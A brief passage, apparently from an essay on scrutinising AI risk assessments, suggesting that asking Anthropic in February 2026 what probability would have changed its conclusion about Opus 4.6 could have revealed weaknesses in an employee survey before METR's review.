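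The same questions work for a frontier model. Asking Anthropic in February 2026 what probability would have changed its conclusion about Opus 4.6 could have exposed the weakness of the employee survey months before METR published its review.
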